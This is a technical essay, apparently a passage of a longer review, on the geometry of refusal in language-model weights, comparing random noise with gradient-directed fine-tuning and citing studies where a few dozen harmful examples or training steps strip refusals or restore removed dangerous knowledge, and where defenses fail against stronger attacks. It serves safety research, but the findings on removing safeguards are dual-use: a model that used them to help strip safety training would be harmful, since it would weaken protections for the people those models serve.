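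Zhang and colleagues also report that the "intrinsic dimension" of safety is below 20. They took the gradient from one refusal, kept its top 20 rank-1 pieces in each matrix, and found that adding these to a damaged model restored its refusals. Llama 2 7B has 224 matrices of the kind they studied, which makes 4,480 pieces in all. If the strength of every piece could vary independently, k would be 4,480, and an aimed change would have about a 1,250-fold advantage over a random one. But the team kept the pieces in their original proportions and adjusted only their overall strength, so the repair moved the weights along a single direction. The experiment shows that one direction can be enough to restore refusal, but it doesn't show how many directions can destroy it.

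### Safety training in a nearly orthogonal subspace

Even if a model's safety behavior doesn't naturally occupy a small subspace, developers may be able to confine it to one. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, comparing ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights with LoRA.

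Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA both made Llama 3.1 8B much more resistant to attack, but ordinary fine-tuning on safety data alone severely damaged its other abilities. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 18.3 percent to 0.05 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.45 percent with LoRA. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 54.5 to 9.3 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 53.5 with LoRA. LoRA's updates were larger in most layers, so smaller weight changes don't explain why it preserved the score better.

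Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the weight updates. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight leading input directions of the original weights with those of the update and took the largest cosine between any pair. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, the cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, while for ordinary fine-tuning it was generally above 0.4. LoRA updates trained on finance or code overlapped with the original directions more than the safety updates did.

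A cosine below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest among all the pairs in a model of this size would be about 0.06. So the LoRA safety updates overlapped with the model's main input directions about as little as random updates would have. Ordinary fine-tuning overlapped with them far more than expected by chance.

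This is good evidence that developers can add refusals without disturbing much else, but it doesn't give a value for k. The team varied the LoRA rank from 4 to 20, and the number of significant rank-1 pieces in the update always equaled the rank they had chosen, so the experiment couldn't show how many directions safety needs. The models had also learned to refuse many harmful requests before this training, and those refusals may depend on other directions.

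### The objection that the directions serve all learning

Ponkshe and colleagues argue that the supposed safety directions are directions of learning in general. They tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with about 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they took the leading output directions of the difference between the aligned and base weights, keeping between 1 and 99 percent of the ranks. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 math problems or on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They projected each fine-tuning update onto the subspace those directions span, added only that part to the aligned model, and tested the result. Random subspaces of the same rank served as controls.

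The updates did not concentrate in the candidate subspace. For both math and harmful training, the projected share rose in proportion to the number of ranks kept, just as it did for random subspaces. Yet the part of an update inside the candidate subspace usually had more effect than an equally large part in a random one. In Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the average harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on the five-point scale. Keeping only the part of the update in the top quarter of the alignment difference's ranks raised the score to 2.34, compared with 1.91 for a random quarter.

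The table converts the published scores for a quarter of the ranks into percentages of the full update's effect.

| Model | Math gain, random quarter | Math gain, top quarter | Harm, random quarter | Harm, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 21% | 43% | 19% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17% | 35% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18% | 27% | 4% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 0% | 12% | 32% |
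| Llama 2 7B | 30% | 40% | 10% | 36% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful training alike. The two smallest models fit that conclusion well, but in the three larger ones the top directions increased harm much more clearly than math ability, which suggests some connection to safety. The math figures are rough, however, because accuracy changed by only 7 to 11 percentage points in those three models and the published scores are rounded to the nearest point.

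The team then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80 percent math and 20 percent harmful examples, and tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and math ability fell together. Removing the top directions reduced math ability more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

In a third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace outside the top directions of the alignment difference. If one existed, harmful fine-tuning and alignment training should share it, since one weakens refusal and the other strengthens it. They compared the leading directions of each pair of updates. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the overlap between harmful training and alignment was never the largest. Math training and harmful training overlapped more. The results were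 similar for a model whose safety training used direct preference optimization, a different method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which could hide a subspace specific to safety. So the team fine-tuned base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails and repeated the tests. In these models, the safety update overlapped most with math training. But the fine-tuning hadn't made the models very safe, so their updates may have contained little safety behavior to find. The average harmfulness score fell from 4.13 to 3.41 for the Llama model with 1 billion weights, and from 4.27 to 3.54 for the one with 7 billion.

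Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace in the activations either. They ran math problems and two collections of harmful prompts through the models and compared the leading directions of the activations. The directions for the two harmful collections didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the math problems. This result concerns how a model represents prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how sensitive the model's refusals are to weight changes.

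### What a defender of premise 1 can reply

Premise 1 doesn't require the sensitive directions to affect only safety. A random change misses a small subspace whether that subspace controls refusal alone or both refusal and arithmetic. Exclusivity does matter for the defenses that Ponkshe and colleagues criticize, which try to remove the harmful part of a fine-tuning update and keep the useful part. They also found that some directions have unusually large effects, which supports the idea that sensitivity is uneven.

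This reply defends premise 1 but weakens premise 2. If useful and harmful training rely on the same directions, a company that fine-tunes for a harmless purpose has a reason to move the weights along those directions, so its update is harder to treat as random.

The experiments also raise a problem separate from exclusivity. If only the part of a change inside the safety subspace does appreciable damage, as premise 5 says, then the part of a harmful update inside the true safety subspace should do nearly all the harm of the full update. But when Ponkshe and colleagues kept the top 1 percent of ranks, the published scores imply only 1 to 13 percent of the full increase in harmfulness. In Llama 2 7B, even the top half produced only about 52 percent. The leading directions of the alignment difference are too few to contain most of the damage, even though the top 1 percent in each matrix amounts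 to tens of thousands of dimensions or more.

A defender can answer that this is the wrong subspace. The alignment difference ranks directions by how far training moved the weights, but premise 5 is about how sharply behavior responds when the weights change. A 100-dimensional subspace defined by the Fisher matrix could be spread across all the output directions the team tested, and projecting onto whole output directions would not isolate it. The objection is therefore strong against defining the subspace by the alignment difference, but much weaker against the Fisher definition. The direct evidence for the Fisher definition is still the spectra from 100 examples.

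The defender could also use a measure that doesn't need a sharp boundary. Zhang and colleagues use effective rank, which is the sum of all the curvatures divided by the largest one, or Tr(F)/λ_max for the Fisher matrix. Under the quadratic damage formula, the most damaging change of a given length does n/(effective rank) times as much damage as a random change of that length does on average. In the earlier example of 100 sharp directions with a long tail of tiny curvatures, the effective rank is 800, so the most damaging change does almost 9 million times as much damage as the average random one. If 1 percent of the directions had equal curvature and the rest had none, the ratio would be 100.

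Effective rank includes the tail of small curvatures and needs no cutoff between safety directions and the rest. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is small for the curvature of the safety loss, citing the singular values of their gradients, but those values describe the shape of a gradient within each weight matrix, not the curvature of the loss. Measuring effective rank wouldn't require storing the full Fisher matrix F, only estimating its trace and largest curvature. The trace equals the average squared length of the gradient over responses sampled from the model, and standard methods can estimate the largest curvature by repeatedly multiplying a vector by F.

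## How optimization concentrates a change in the subspace

Premise 4 is that optimization can put most of a weight change's length into the safety subspace. Part of this follows from calculus, and the rest depends on whether an attacker's available objectives have gradients that point into the subspace and on how much training it takes to follow them.

### The gain from one step

Let G be the gradient of a smooth objective at the model's current weights. A short step of length η in direction u, where u has length 1, changes the objective by about

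η (G · u) = η |G| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the step and the gradient. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the step points along the gradient, so no step of this length gains more than η|G|.

For a random step, the squared cosine averages 1/n. The change in the objective is therefore typically around η|G|/√n, and half the time it is a loss. In a model with 7 billion weights, a step along the gradient gains about 84,000 times as much as a typical random step. Trying many random steps and keeping the best one barely helps. The best of a million gains about 4.9 times the typical amount, which is still only 1/17,000 of the gain along the gradient. (Averaging the results of many random steps works better, and evolution strategies rely on this.)

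The ratio of √n doesn't depend on k, the dimension of the safety subspace, because the gradient combines all the directions that affect the objective into one.

### The objective an attacker follows

A model that already refuses reliably is close to the minimum of its safety loss, the quantity that safety training reduces. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the safety loss gives an attacker no direction to follow. A directed change has to follow the gradient of something else, usually the loss on harmful answers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) builds a defense against an attacker who follows that gradient. The method computes the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, takes one step of fixed length that lowers this loss, and measures the gradient again. It then trains the model toward weights at which such a step lowers the loss only a little.

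Why should the gradient of a different objective point into the safety subspace? Consider a model that can respond to a harmful request in only two ways, complying with probability p or refusing with probability 1 − p. Let G be the gradient of log p, which an attacker wants to increase. The safety loss is −log(1 − p), and its gradient works out to

pG / (1 − p).

The two gradients lie along the same line. When p is one in a thousand, the safety gradient is about a thousandth as long as the attacker's. As p approaches zero, the safety gradient vanishes, but the attacker's doesn't have to, because log p can keep rising steeply even when p is tiny.

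The Fisher information matrix for this request is

F = p/(1 − p) · GGᵀ,

which has curvature in only one direction, that of G. With many requests, F is an average of such matrices, and the attacker's overall gradient is a combination of the same directions. In this simplified model, the harmful gradient lies entirely inside the subspace that the Fisher definition picks out. Zhang and colleagues report something similar in real models, where the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to harmful gradients.

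Training a real model on particular harmful answers also changes its tone, format and knowledge, so some of the gradient will fall outside the most sensitive directions. According to premise 4, most of the length can fall inside them, but the warning about deliberate removal holds even if much less of it does. In the running example, a directed change with only a tenth of its length in the safety subspace has 700,000 times the projected share of an average random change.

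### Worst and average damage under the quadratic formula

Near the minimum of the safety loss, the quadratic formula ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ describes the damage from a weight change Δθ. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) distinguishes three ways to measure how fast a loss rises around a point: in the worst direction, in an average direction and in the direction of the gradient.

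A step of length η in the worst direction causes η²λ_max/2 of damage, where λ_max is the largest curvature, while a random step of the same length causes η²Tr(F)/(2n) on average. The worst step is therefore nλ_max/Tr(F) times as damaging, which is n divided by the effective rank, Tr(F)/λ_max. If k directions have the same curvature λ and the rest have none, the trace is kλ and the ratio is n/k, which is 70 million in the running example.

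A single gradient step can miss the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Wen and colleagues prove that penalizing the rise in loss along the gradient favors solutions whose smallest nonzero curvature is low, while penalizing the worst-case rise favors solutions whose largest curvature is low.

Repeated gradient steps concentrate a weight change in the safety subspace. Suppose the safety loss has curvature 1 along the 100 safety directions and none along all others. An optimizer starts from a small random change, which has 0.0000014 percent of its squared length in the subspace, and repeatedly adds a tenth of the loss's gradient. Each step multiplies the part inside the subspace by 1.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The subspace's share of the squared length grows to 0.02 percent after 50 steps, 73 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 120. At step 100, the whole change is still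 only about twice as long as the initial random change.

These curvatures depend partly on how a network's weights represent its function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Making a ten times larger and b ten times smaller leaves every output the same, but multiplies the curvature along b by 100 and divides the curvature along a by 100. Two sets of weights with identical behavior could therefore have different values of nλ_max/Tr(F). *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reduces this problem by scaling perturbations to the size of each weight.

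### The distance to a boundary

On any one prompt, a model either refuses or complies, whereas damage in the quadratic formula is gradual. A boundary in weight space separates the weights that produce refusal from those that produce compliance, so the relevant quantity is the length of the weight change needed to cross it.

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the model. The shortest route is perpendicular to it. A route whose direction has cosine c with the perpendicular has to be r/|c| long. For a random direction, |c| is around 1/√n, so the route is around r√n long.

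If someone searches for the best route within a random subspace of m dimensions, the best direction is the projection of the perpendicular onto that subspace. Its cosine with the perpendicular is about √(m/n), so the distance is about r√(n/m). Fawzi and colleagues proved a theorem for image classifiers that gives these same distances, with d in place of n.

In this theorem, m counts the directions in which the searcher can move, whereas k counts the directions to which the model is sensitive. A flat boundary has only one sensitive direction, its perpendicular, so k = 1 whatever m is. An attacker who can adjust every weight has m = n and can take the shortest route to the boundary.

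The estimate is precise when m is large. For two classes and m of at least 250, the distance has at least a 70 percent probability of being within about 15 percent of r√(n/m). For a single random direction, the range at the same probability is 0.3 to 33 times r√n, because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. The distance is more than eight times r√n for about one in ten directions.

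Real boundaries bend, and a random route is so long that a slight bend can matter. By the time it has covered a distance of r√n, a boundary with radius of curvature R has bent by roughly r²n/2R. This stays smaller than r only if R is greater than rn/2, so the required radius grows in proportion to n. The theorem's formal condition is stricter. It requires

R ≥ 5ζ r n/m,

where R is the radius at the boundary's sharpest bend and ζ is a factor of at least 1 that grows as m falls. For random noise on an image of 160,000 numbers, R must be at least 800,000 times r. For a model with 7 billion weights, it must be at least 35 billion times r.

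If the boundary fails this condition, an aimed change can have a much smaller advantage over a random one. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 5,000r around the refusing region, a random route would cross it after about 100r, compared with 84,000r for a flat boundary. If the boundary bent away from the model, a random route might never cross it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it limits the sharpest bend anywhere, while a random route is affected mainly by the average bend across all directions. Still, the condition means that the √n result can't simply be extended from images to models with billions of weights.

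Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation in random subspaces with a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimensions. The average distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries were flat enough to meet the condition when the subspace dimension m was about a thousandth of the full dimension n. A subspace of that size still has far more dimensions than a single random direction.

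The theorem is geometric, so it applies to weights as well as pixels wherever its conditions hold. Applying it to refusals requires further assumptions. The boundary must be smooth, but it may not be for a chatbot, which writes one word at a time, because changing one word can alter everything that follows. Each prompt also has its own boundary, and a useful attack must cross hundreds of them with the same weight change.

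A long random change may reduce the model's output to gibberish before it produces compliance. Suppose a directed change equal to 1 percent of the weights' length ended refusals. By the flat-boundary estimate, a random change would have to be 840 times the length of the weights to do the same, which would destroy the original model completely.

### What it costs to find the direction

The gradient has an entry for every weight, and backpropagation computes all of them together. Each layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W to give an output z = Wa. Backpropagation starts from the objective and works backward through the layers. At each layer it computes a list e of slopes, which measure how the objective responds to each entry of z. The slope for the weight in row i and column j is then eᵢaⱼ, which takes one multiplication. Passing the slopes back to the previous layer means computing Wᵀe,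 which takes one more multiplication per weight.

Running the layer forward also takes one multiplication per weight, which brings the total to about three per weight. This is why Thinking Machines estimates that a training pass needs three times the arithmetic of running the model. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix, computing all 16.8 million slopes for one token takes about 50 million multiplications.

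The number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of weights, n, either. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for repairing a model's safety that depends on the effective rank of the curvature, not on n. Under their assumptions, textbook analysis of gradient descent gives a stronger result, which contains neither n nor the effective rank. With a step size of 1/λ_max, each step multiplies the remaining excess loss by at most 1 − μ/λ_max, where μ measures how steep the loss stays while it is above its minimum.

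Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use a related bound to ask how a developer might slow an attacker down. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough is about

D √(2λ/ε) − 1,

where D is the distance to the target weights, λ is an upper limit on the curvature and ε is the excess loss the attacker will accept. Four times the curvature doubles the number of steps, because an optimizer must take smaller steps on a sharply curved surface to avoid overshooting.

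The defense by Rosati and colleagues changes curvature without changing the model's behavior. It enlarges the dominant components of selected weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. Training then needs steps so small that they stop having any numerical effect. But Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the resources this takes grow only linearly with the model's size. Their proof covers a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training.

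### How little training has been enough

In the widest test of directed removal, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, tuning each attack separately for each model. Eight attacks trained the weights, and one altered the model's internal representations. A judge scored the responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10 percent.

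The limit on lost ability matters because optimizing only for harmfulness can severely damage the model's general abilities. Without the limit, one attack cut a Qwen model's knowledge score from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may be too weak to give useful help with them.

Having more weights did not protect a model. Training on 64 harmful examples raised a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion to 0.93. Models from the same families with 8 billion weights reached 0.81 and 0.83 under the same kind of attack. This fits the geometry, in which extra dimensions dilute a random change but not a directed one.

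Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then tried to repair each with a single example of a refusal. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

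The repair used ten passes over the one example, and it worked equally well after training on 1,000 harmful examples. The choice of example mattered. In a damaged Llama 2 model, a general refusal to help bypass security checks brought the success rate to zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4 percent. Directed weight changes can evidently remove or restore refusal with little training, which suggests that the harmful training had suppressed refusal without erasing what the model needed to produce it.

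These results extend a pattern that was clear by 2024. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples for five passes each, and its attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 0.2 percent to 85, 90 and 95 percent, respectively. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones changed the direction of the update and kept the rate at 0.2 percent, even with ten passes.

Restoring dangerous knowledge can also take very few training steps. Rosati and colleagues tested nine methods meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, or to make that knowledge hard to restore. With a medium step size, between about 23 and 70 training steps brought accuracy on a test of that knowledge from 20–34 percent back to 61–64 percent. With steps a tenth as large, seven of the nine methods resisted better, and accuracy was between 31 and 56 percent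 after 510 steps.

Few of these studies report the length of the weight change, but the step size gives a rough limit. Adam, the most common optimizer, moves each weight by at most about the step size at each update. If the team used it, 30 steps at the middle setting moved no weight by more than about 0.0003. The evolution strategies run described earlier added noise five times that size to each weight of its trial copies.

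*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction found by harmful training with the alignment direction, which runs from the base model to the aligned one. In Llama 2 7B, safety collapsed after a much shorter move along the harmful direction. The paper also argues that the harmful direction is unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.00063 compared with 0.0085 for random directions.

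The control casts doubt on that second claim. Two random directions among 7 billion weights should have an average cosine of about 0.00001, or about 0.0002 within a single 4096-by-4096 matrix. The cosine reported for random directions is far above both, so the random updates were probably not isotropic, or the calculation used far fewer dimensions. The harmful direction overlaps the alignment direction more than either theoretical value predicts. The difference in how far the model could move along each direction doesn't depend on these cosines.

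Defenses have worked better against weak attacks than strong ones. Hossain and colleagues weakened one attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2 percent of the training data harmful. One defense, tuned against this attack, reduced the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every model they tested with the tuned defenses scored at least 0.82.

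The strongest resistance so far comes from models that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered it out of the original training data. These models withstood more adversarial training, in both distinct examples and total steps, than any earlier study of biological knowledge had tried. An attacker has to teach them the missing knowledge, which takes far more than a small weight change that crosses a refusal boundary.

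## What random weight changes do to trained language models

If random weight changes are harmless because they miss a small safety subspace, trained language models should keep refusing harmful requests even under large amounts of random noise. Noise experiments partly support this prediction. But the measured advantage of gradient-directed changes over random ones is closer to a factor of tens than to the tens of thousands that a very small subspace would imply.

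### The safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues measured how refusal changes near the trained weights of four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They drew a random Gaussian direction, moved the weights along it in small steps both ways, and counted how many of 80 AdvBench instructions each altered model failed to refuse. They rescaled the direction in each layer to match the norm of that layer's weights, so a multiplier α of 0.1 changes every layer's weights by a tenth of their norm. Layers with larger weights receive more noise, so the noise is isotropic within a layer but not across the whole model.

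All four models had what the team calls a safety basin, a region around the original weights where the attack success rate stayed at its original level. Outside it, the rate jumped almost like a step function. The models had broken down completely by the time the perturbation reached about half the weights' length. Performance on ordinary tasks peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. The team detected refusals with a phrase list, which counts gibberish as a failure to refuse. However, it reports that the models still wrote fluently where the success rate was high, so they apparently stop refusing before they lose the ability to write.

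The basin's size was also somewhat related to how directed changes affected safety. Peng and colleagues averaged the safety margin over all multipliers between −0.5 and 0.5, and found that models with a higher average were safer after fine-tuning. Llama 3 ranked first and Vicuna last, although all four models had refused nearly every instruction before any change.

For Llama 2, the average over three random directions was already close to the average over eight. If refusal depended on a single direction, some random changes would have almost no component along it, and the basin would look far wider in some draws than in others. The test is coarse, but the similar averages suggest that more than a few directions matter and that many small effects add up to cause the collapse.

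Larger models had wider basins. The k/n calculation doesn't explain this, because Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to the size of the weights, and adding weights doesn't protect a model when the noise per weight stays the same.

### The basin along harmful directions

A basin that looks equally wide in random directions can still be narrow in a few specific ones. Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move three models' weights before safety failed, first along the alignment direction and then along the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

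| Model | Tolerated α, alignment direction | Tolerated α, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

These tolerances are better evidence of a lopsided basin than the paper's cosines. Peng and colleagues give the average cosine between two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/(πn)), so the random baseline of 0.0085 would fit an n of only about 8,800.

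The alignment direction isn't random either, so the safety argument requires comparing the harmful direction with the random ones in the earlier maps. Yang and colleagues followed the same mapping method, so the multipliers should be roughly comparable. In Llama 2, safe behavior ended after a move of about 1 percent of the weights' length along the harmful direction, or at most about 50 percent in a random direction. The random move was therefore at most about 50 times as long as the harmful one. If the safety subspace had 100 dimensions, the random move would have had to be 83 times as long as the weights themselves.

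This gap gives a rough estimate of k. Suppose that damage depends only on the length of the change inside a k-dimensional subspace, that all directions in the subspace are equally sensitive, and that the harmful direction lies inside it. Then a random change of length 0.5 must have a component of length 0.0099 in the subspace, so √(k/n) is about 0.02 and k is about 2.7 million in a model with 7 billion weights. If the basin ends before length 0.5 in random directions, k is larger. If some directions are sharper than the harmful one, the effective rank is smaller.

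The estimate also assumes that the damage formula still works when the noise is half as long as the weights, which is doubtful. The safety subspace may be much smaller than estimated, and long random changes may destroy refusals by damaging everything else. In that case, premise 5, that the rest of the change does next to nothing, fails at these lengths. Either way, random noise ends refusals at much shorter lengths than a 100-dimensional safety subspace would explain.

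### Training by noise and training by gradient

Evolution strategies (ES) offer a different test because they train a model by adding up random noise, which moves its weights a long way. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compares ES with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and 200 training prompts for each of four tasks.

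ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, 100 steps of ES raised accuracy from 20.5 to 75.1 percent, and GRPO raised it to 74.5 percent. ES did better on math problems (72.4 percent versus 68.8), and GRPO did better on chemistry questions (74.9 percent versus 68.1). ES needed about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO.

Their weight changes were very different. The table covers one model trained on all four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps per task. The prediction is the length expected from a pure random walk, √(α²Tn/N), where α is now the step size (0.00075), T the number of steps so far and N the number of noisy copies per step (30).

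| After training on | ES length | Random-walk prediction | GRPO length | Cosine between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.28 | 86.8 | 1.00 | 0.00010 |
| Math | 122.76 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 0.00016 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 150.4 | 1.65 | 0.00022 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 173.00 | 173.7 | 1.84 | 0.00027 |

The ES model has thus moved almost exactly as far as if it had learned nothing, even though it has learned as much as its GRPO counterpart. The paper explains this by splitting each ES update into a signal and a random walk. The signal, which is the average movement along the gradient, is at most α per step. The random part is about α√(n/N) long, or 8.7 in this model, which is at least 11,600 times the length of the signal.

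If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the signal grows faster than the random part over repeated steps. After 100 steps, the signal adds up to at most 0.075, while the random part, which grows only with the square root of the number of steps, reaches 87. The ratio of the random part to the signal falls from 11,600 after one step to about 1,160 after 100.

Curvature determines which parts of the noise persist. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by

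γ = 1 − ασλ/σ_R

and adds noise with variance α²/N. Here σ is the size of the noise in the trial copies and σ_R is the spread of their scores. In a flat direction, λ is 0 and γ is 1, so nothing pulls the weights back and the variance grows to Tα²/N after T steps. In a curved direction with γ between 0 and 1, the variance levels off at α²/(N(1 − γ²)). Idealized gradient descent feels the same pull without the noise, so it doesn't move in flat directions at all.

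In longer runs of 500 steps on one task, the squared distance grew 3.6 percent more slowly than a pure random walk predicts in the Qwen model and 2.4 percent faster in a Llama model. Most directions in weight space evidently have little effect on the trained task, but we can't tell from this result how many are exceptions. With a shortfall of 3.6 percent, the 4 billion dimensions could include over 100 million directions that resist movement, and a direction with slight curvature would look flat over a run of this length.

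The cosines are small but larger than chance would produce. Two random directions among 4 billion weights have an average cosine of about 0.000013, and the measured values are 8 to 21 times that. They are still too small for ES to have simply found the GRPO solution and added noise to it. If it had, the cosine after the first task would be the ratio of the lengths of the two weight changes, 1/87 or about 0.011, which is more than 100 times the measured value.

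The paper reconciles the cosines with its theory by estimating them as √(k/n), where k is the number of task-relevant directions and is set to about 100. That formula gives only the scaling and omits how far each method moves per direction, so the match is weak evidence for that value of k. A more natural reading is that ES and GRPO improved the same skill largely through different weight changes. The ES change extended only 0.009 along the GRPO direction, less than a hundredth of the distance GRPO covered.

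The team also tested three evenly spaced points on the straight line between the final ES and GRPO models. Accuracy didn't collapse at any of them, so the team found no barrier between the two models on these tasks, even though one had moved 1.84 and the other 173.

### What the random walk costs

The irrelevant movement lowered the ES model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 percent over the four tasks, while the GRPO model's score rose to 78.3 percent. After 100, 200, 300 and 400 ES steps, the ES model's score had fallen by a total of 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points. This roughly matches the quadratic formula, which predicts that the expected damage from random steps grows in proportion to their number. On a test of following instructions, however, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

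ES also changed the model's behavior on tasks it wasn't being trained on. When ES trained the model on math, the model's output probabilities on chemistry questions shifted by a median of 0.31 nats (a unit of divergence between probability distributions) across three runs, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. Average Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 74.5 percent just after the Countdown stage to 64.9 percent after the last task, with large differences among the three runs, while under GRPO it hardly changed.

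To separate the effect of direction from that of distance, the team moved the original model along each method's direction and along random ones. Scores on general tests declined in much the same way along the ES direction as along random directions, and declined faster for a given distance along the GRPO direction. Random movement outside the important directions therefore does a little damage per unit of distance, and ES moves far enough for that damage to add up and show in the scores.

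In these experiments, the team measured task performance but didn't test whether either model still refused harmful requests. If refusal depended on 100 directions, the random walk would have moved the model about 0.014 within that subspace after the first task. GRPO's change had a total length of only 1.00, but it would have moved the model farther within the subspace if more than 1.4 percent of that length, or about one part in 5,300 of its squared length, lay there. A gradient-directed change can therefore do more damage to refusals than a random change 87 times as long.

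### Noisy copies that do worse than their parent

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) documents that a model can improve by averaging random weight changes even when almost every one of those changes makes it worse. Early in training, many of the randomly changed copies outscore the parent model. Partway through, the share of better copies drops to about zero, yet the parent keeps improving. This happens in language models with 7 billion weights and in an image classifier with only 60,000.

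The team saved versions of Qwen 2.5 7B during training on Sudoku and Countdown, and tested 300 random perturbations of each version at several noise levels. Adding noise to the original model barely changed the average score on these tasks, although individual copies varied more as the noise grew. By step 100, scores fell consistently as the noise increased. By step 500 in the Sudoku run, copies with the noise level used in training scored several standard deviations below the version without added noise.

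The copies are worse because of curvature. In billions of dimensions, all the noise vectors have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, σ²Tr(Q)/2, where Q is the matrix of curvatures for the task. The method subtracts the average score before weighting the noise vectors, which removes this shared drop and keeps the differences between good and bad directions.

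The parent then takes a much shorter step than the copies did. Averaging 30 noise vectors shrinks the random part of the update, and the step size then halves it, leaving it about 1/11 as long as the noise in one copy. Curvature increases the loss in proportion to the square of the length, so the increase is only about 1/120 as large for the update as for each copy. The gain along the gradient can easily exceed that increase.

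With a quarter or a tenth of the usual noise, more copies scored higher than the parent, but training progressed more slowly because tiny irregularities in the scores obscured the differences between directions.

The most important finding for the safety argument is that a model's robustness to random noise can change during training, even though its size and architecture stay the same. The model had little Sudoku skill to lose at first, and its performance became fragile as it improved. Safety training also pushes a behavior toward peak performance. The flat floor of the safety basin shows that refusal can still be robust to noise, but the Sudoku result means developers can't assume this for every trained behavior or every stage of training.

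### Random changes that improve a model

Random weight changes can also improve a model's performance on particular tasks. *Neural Thickets* reports that such improvements are common near the weights of large pretrained models. The paper adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and counts how often a perturbed copy beats the original by a given margin. The share of such copies rises with model size. Most are specialists, which improve on one task and get worse at others.

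This is easier to reconcile with a theory in which random changes almost always miss the directions that matter once we hold the noise per weight fixed. Noise of 0.005 on every weight moves the model by about 0.005 along any given direction, however many other directions there are. That can change the model's answers if its behavior is sensitive enough.

The paper combines these specialists by trying up to 5,000 random perturbations, keeping the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and taking a vote among the resulting models. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the large gains but found that the gains don't depend on changing the weights. Their alternative keeps the model frozen and, for each vote, adds a different fixed random bias to the scores the model assigns to possible next words. The table shows accuracy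 on Countdown for OLMo 3 7B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% |
| Vote of 50 copies with weight noise | 91.7% |
| Vote of 50 frozen models with random output biases | 90.7% |
| Vote over ordinary random samples, no selection | 92.1% |
| One model with averaged weights ("model soup") | 68.4% |

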